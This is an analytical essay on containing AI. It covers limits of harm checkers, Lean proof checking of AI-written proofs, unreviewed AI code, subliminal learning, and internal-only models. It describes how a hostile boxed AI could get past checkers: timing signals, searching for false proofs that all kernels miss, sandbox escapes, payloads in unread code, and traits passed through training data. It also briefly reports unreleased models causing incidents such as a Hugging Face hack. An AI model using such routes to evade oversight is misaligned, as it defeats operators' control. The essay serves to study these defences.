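"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" uses the halting problem to show that there can be no perfect harm checker. For any program T and input I, one can write a program that simulates T on I and then does harm if T halts. A perfect checker could therefore decide whether T halts on I for every T and I, which Turing showed to be impossible. The paper then assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, and concludes that nobody can compute whether to let it act. The same proof applies to programs that a boxed AI hands to its operators.

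### How far the undecidability argument reaches

The proof is correct, but its conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests. In the paper, a machine is containable only if some control strategy stops it whenever it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise. Operators need only the first condition for safety. They could use a checker that spends an hour looking for a proof that a program is harmless and rejects the program if it finds none. If its rules of proof are sound and its definition of harm is right, this checker never approves a harmful program. The theorem implies only that it must also reject some harmless programs, so operators lose some useful programs without becoming less safe.

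Nor does the argument show that a sealed box is dangerous. In fact, it relies on isolation being safe, because the second step works only if T can't hurt anyone while it runs. Short lists of fixed answers also escape it. The AI's reasoning may be impossible to predict, but operators who allow only "1" or "2" have just two outputs to judge, and they can do so before they switch the AI on. (They may judge wrongly, but not because of Turing.)

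Outputs with a checkable specification are another exception. The paper accepts that engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those for train scheduling, but argues that these methods are useless for a superintelligence that takes the state of the world as its input and works on problems like epidemics and poverty. This is a fair objection to verifying the superintelligence itself. But operators who ask a boxed AI for a train-scheduling program have to verify only that program, however complicated the AI is. They still need a specification that rules out every harm they care about, which is much easier to write for trains than for poverty.

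Undecidability also concerns an unlimited range of programs. The paper illustrates this with the busy beaver, the program of a given size that leaves the most marks on a blank tape before it stops. No method finds it for every size, but the paper notes that it can be found for any particular size, with methods that must become more complex as the size grows. When the paper appeared in 2021, people knew the answer only for sizes up to four. In 2024, an online collaboration settled size five with a computer-checked proof. Real operators face a harder problem because the programs they want are vastly larger, and harm to people is much harder to define than marks on a tape.

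Limited computing power can defeat a filter even where undecidability doesn't. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that in some settings no efficient filter outside a model can tell its harmful outputs from safe ones.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* allows that approximate methods might reduce a checker's error rate to an arbitrarily small number above zero. It points out that people already run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety, and that nothing terrible has happened. But few of those programs were written by someone looking for the checker's mistakes. Suppose a checker wrongly approves one harmful program in a billion, and a hostile AI can choose among 2^40 harmful programs that all appear to do what the operators asked. About 1,100 of them would pass, and the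 AI needs to find only one. If the request leaves room for only 1,024 such programs, and the checker's mistakes are spread evenly, the chance that any would pass is about one in a million.

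## Whether output must be read to be useful or dangerous

Computers now process a great deal of AI output that nobody reads, just as a supermarket's order can send out a lorry without anybody reading it. They check proofs, run programs and train new AI systems on text that older ones wrote. What an unread output can do depends on how the computer uses it.

### Seventeen million lines

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. According to the hypothesis, the zeros of a certain function all have a real part of exactly one half, apart from some that mathematicians already understand. If so, the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be. The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The next day the Lean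 and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

One person reading eight hours a day at ten seconds a line would need about 16 years to read the proof, so nobody can have read it in full before the certification. Alpöge called the argument "incredibly long" and wrote that he would do his best to understand it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that he released only the Lean code because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

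The unread proof was useful at once because it showed that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Mathematicians had spent decades proving results that assume the hypothesis, and those results no longer depend on an unproven assumption. Not reading the proof also protected them from the danger that Christiano illustrated in 2010 with a proof of the same hypothesis, since a threat hidden in a valid proof can't frighten people who never read it.

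Anyone who wants the ideas in the proof still has to read something. Torres quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects distilling them to take years. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers a guide written with the help of three AI systems. By November 22 it had reached 265 pages and still depended on thirteen statements that it didn't prove. A shorter version of the Lean proof, with 76,000 lines, appeared on November 25, and Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed it too. At the same pace, a person could read this version in about 26 working days. Readers of a guide that an AI helped write are again exposed to the AI's slant, but they no longer have to rely on the guide to know that the theorem is true.

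### How a proof checker works

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers normally do the checking because there are so many steps. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does it. Authors can use any software they like to find a proof, including an AI, but they must give the kernel every step. In their lecture notes *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) summarise the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs.

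Suppose a proof has established that every multiple of 4 is even and that 12 is a multiple of 4. Its next step is "12 is even", citing those two facts. The kernel puts 12 into the first fact, confirms that the condition matches the second, and accepts the step. If the step were "14 is even", the kernel would reject it, although the statement is true, because the cited facts don't imply it. The check doesn't depend on what the proof is ultimately meant to show or why anyone would want it.

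*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the results of such checks on Alpöge's proof. The exported proof takes up about 61.6 gigabytes, or 490 billion bits. One checker, using 64 processor threads, accepted all 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in a little over three minutes. People who see only whether a checker accepted the proof receive one bit instead of 490 billion.

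In practice they get slightly more than a yes or no. Older versions of two checkers neither accepted nor rejected this proof, because they didn't support one of its features. Sutherland also gives running times to the second, and an AI that could predict them might use them to send a signal. Operators could remove that signal by reporting every result at a fixed time, as Christiano's yes/no filter does.

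As with that filter, the AI can cause a false "no" by withholding a valid proof, but it can't cause a false "yes" if the checker works. People can therefore trust an acceptance without trusting the AI that wrote the proof.

### The statement still needs a reader

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in a post on the Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Two short lines of Lean appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3, but the statement is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. This mistake would do no harm, since nobody could prove the false version. A mistake that made a statement too easy to prove would be worse, because the checker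 would accept the proof.

For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to read only the statement to be proved, a short formula in Mathlib that the AI hadn't written and that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that formula.

Other theorems require much more reading. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of definitions that somebody would have to check to be sure the code states the right theorem. Most of them are in a library that an AI wrote, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results that autumn, and in about 38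 cases the code didn't even state the main theorem of the paper. (OpenAI had never claimed that it did.)

An AI has more ways to cheat if people let it fill in part of the question. The documentation for a Lean tool, Reservoir's *Comparator*, gives an example. Somebody who wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true might ask for a statement S and a proof that S is true exactly when the hypothesis is, expecting S to be "true" or "false". But a solver can choose the hypothesis itself as S, and the proof is then valid without showing whether the hypothesis is true. The documentation therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever the solver supplies a definition.

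The checker also doesn't examine any explanation that comes with the proof, so operators who read the explanation can't take the proof's acceptance as a reason to trust it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared OpenAI's written proof of a result about the equations of fluid flow with the Lean version and found that the two don't correspond. An AI that translates a written proof into Lean can change the argument until the kernel accepts it. The theorem is then proved, provided the Lean statement is the right one, but the written argument may still be wrong.

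### How Lean's maintainers handle untrusted proofs

A Lean file is also a program. Building it runs the author's instructions, which can do anything an ordinary program can. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put it in a sandbox, an isolated area of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. A hostile AI wouldn't need to get a false proof past the kernel if it could take over the computer before the kernel started.

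In *Validating a Lean Proof*, the Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or compromise the system. It treats all unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious. This is a precaution, since Lean's maintainers can't tell from the outside which AI-written proofs are honest.

For possibly malicious proofs, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. An earlier edition of the manual kept this for high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes. The procedure is as follows:

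1. The people who want the theorem write its statement in a file that they control.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox and exports the finished steps as plain data.
3. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the proved statement matches the one in the trusted file.
4. It confirms that the proof relies only on permitted assumptions, normally Lean's three standard axioms.
5. It sends the exported steps through the kernel.

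The checkers for the Riemann proof also worked on an export of this kind, which contains nothing for the computer to run, so hidden instructions in the original files could not reach them.

This is close to what the operators of a boxed AI would want, but the sandbox can fail. Reservoir states that the guarantee holds only if the sandbox does, and includes a workaround for a known flaw in the current sandbox. An operator can reduce the risk by building the proof on one computer and moving only the exported data to another for checking.

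### When the checker is wrong

The kernel can also have flaws. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which holds that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. Lean's kernel accepted the false proof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker.

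Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the two programs had unrelated faults. The kernel failed to check one part of the proof. The older version of nanoda checked that part but accepted an expression it should have rejected. Somebody had fixed nanoda the week before, and de Moura and his colleagues fixed the kernel within an hour of receiving a report of its fault.

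De Moura concludes that a second checker still helps, because the false proof needed two separate faults. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is more sceptical and knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that had got past a proof assistant's own kernel. But when a researcher at OpenAI used an AI to look for more faults in Lean's kernel, nanoda caught all the faults the AI found. If two checkers each miss one false proof in a million, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a trillion. But a hostile boxed AI would look for a false proof that both miss, like the Collatz proof.

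The best remedy is a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026) describes developing one, con-leche, in the months before Alpöge's announcement. Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision, as de Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude thus helped find the Riemann proof and also wrote one of the checkers that accepted it. That would be alarming if the AI were hostile and people had no other checker, but the official kernel checks con-leche's proof, and several checkers by other people also accepted the Riemann proof.

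Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean without being asked. The danger from unread proofs is therefore mostly theoretical so far, and people know to look for it in a small program and a short statement.

### Code that runs before anyone reads it

Programs are different because a computer carries out their instructions instead of just checking them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. They propose each code change in a pull request, which colleagues can review before the change becomes part of the product. AI came to write about 90% of these requests, and their number rose to 3.1 times the level of early 2025, while the number of developers reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

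The company kept up mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Towards the end of the study, the company began approving some changes automatically after an AI review.

The share of pull requests with a human reviewer fell from 89% to 68% while the total number grew. If the percentages and the totals cover the same periods, then 11 of every 100 pull requests at the start had no human reviewer. Later there were 310 for every original 100, and about 99 of those had none. The number without human review therefore grew about ninefold, even though people reviewed more than twice as many as before.

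Other studies also find that much AI-written code gets little human review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-written pull requests received no review, and automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing on the rest. The people who took part were often steering the agent rather than independently examining its code. But a study of 278,790 review conversations found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with code written by people, so they don't simply approve the AI code they look at.

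The figures measure only whether a second person took part in a pull request. The developer who asked for the code may have read it even if there was no reviewer, and a recorded reviewer may not have read every line. Even so, a good deal of the code running in 2026 has very likely never had an attentive human reader.

This code is useful, or the company would have no reason to run it. It can also do damage without being read, as Christiano's galaxy program could, because it takes effect when a computer runs it, without anyone having to be persuaded. Tests catch some faults before release, but only in situations that somebody thought to test.

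He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed. This is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, which tend to cause noticeable problems. It is much weaker evidence about payloads, because developers reverse a change only when they see something wrong with it, and a payload that works well shows no sign of a problem.

An AI reviewer is a different sort of safeguard from a proof checker, which applies fixed rules that people can study or prove correct. The reviewer forms a judgement about whatever the code contains, including comments and names, and nobody can prove that its judgement is sound. If the same model wrote the code, the reviewer may have the same blind spots, and it could also be the receiver of a hidden message.

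### Training on numbers

A computer can also use unread output to train another AI. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw away any reply that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the training data contained no words.

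Cloud and colleagues trained another teacher to write insecure code, which also made it give hostile answers on other subjects. They filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the lists of numbers it generated. A student trained on the filtered lists still gave harmful answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students whose teachers were normal.

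The effect generally appeared only when the teacher and the student started from the same base model, the model before this extra training. Numbers from a small OpenAI model had no such effect on Alibaba's Qwen model. This suggests that the numbers don't contain a message about owls that any good reader could find.

A toy model with two adjustable weights, a and b, shows why the starting point matters. Its liking for cats is a, and its answer in a number task is a + b. The teacher and the student both start with a = 0 and b = 0. Developers then train the teacher to like cats, which raises its a to 1, so its answer in the number task also rises to 1.

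The student's developers train it only to give the teacher's answer in the number task. Both weights contribute equally to that answer, so training changes them by equal amounts, and the student ends up with a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. It now likes cats, although nothing in its training was about them. A different student starts with a = 0 and b = 3, so training lowers its answer from 3 to 1. It ends up with a = −1 and b = 2, and likes cats less than before.

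Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result. Let δ be a small change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that gives the effect of small changes in the weights on the outputs. A student with the same starting weights sees a difference of about Jδ between the teacher's outputs and its own. If it learns by reducing the squared error, one small step changes its weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is a small positive number. The step's overlap with the teacher's change is:

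δ · ηJᵀJδ = η |Jδ|² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, so whatever inputs the developers use, the step can't move the student away from the teacher's change, and it usually moves the student some way towards that change. The proof covers one small step, and real training consists of many, so experiments are needed to measure how strong the effect is in practice.

Later work suggests the effect is real but fragile. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) reproduced it in Gemma, an open model from Google. They traced it largely to a few places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have written different things, and found that rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that uses less computing power by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and adjusting a small set of added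 ones. If so, developers could avoid the effect by using another training method.

That explanation probably can't cover every case, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small image-recognition network that they trained without LoRA. OpenAI also doesn't publish the details of its training service, so nobody outside the company knows which method produced the strongest results with language models.

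The teacher models weren't trying to pass on their preference for owls, so it was a by-product rather than a payload. But a student model with the same starting weights can pick up a trait just by being trained on the output. It doesn't need the prearranged code that a human accomplice would, and no message has to be found. A person who inspected the lists of numbers would have seen only numbers, and developers often train new models on the output of older ones.

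The operators of a boxed AI could avoid this route by never using its answers to train a related model. They and everyone they shared the answers with would have to follow that rule for as long as the answers existed.

### Keeping a model inside the company

Companies face a version of this problem with their unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that in November 2026, many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The article's more than two dozen sources, most of them anonymous, said that staff were debating whether to keep the most advanced models for internal use only. Some insiders want the companies to stop training new models.

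Internal use has some of the advantages of a box. Fewer people can use the model, outsiders can't give it harmful tasks, and its developers can shut it down without taking a product away from customers. In one version of the idea, the public would benefit from products in fields such as science and mathematics without having direct access to the model.

But a model in internal use isn't sealed, and much of its output may go to machines. It can write code for the company's systems and training data for its successors. It can also affect people outside the company without being released. Mills reports that an unreleased "research" version of Claude produced the Riemann proof, and that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

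An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. Anthropic also said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to do more security work. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Slower releases would give both companies more time for testing, but they would not limit what a model does inside the company before release.
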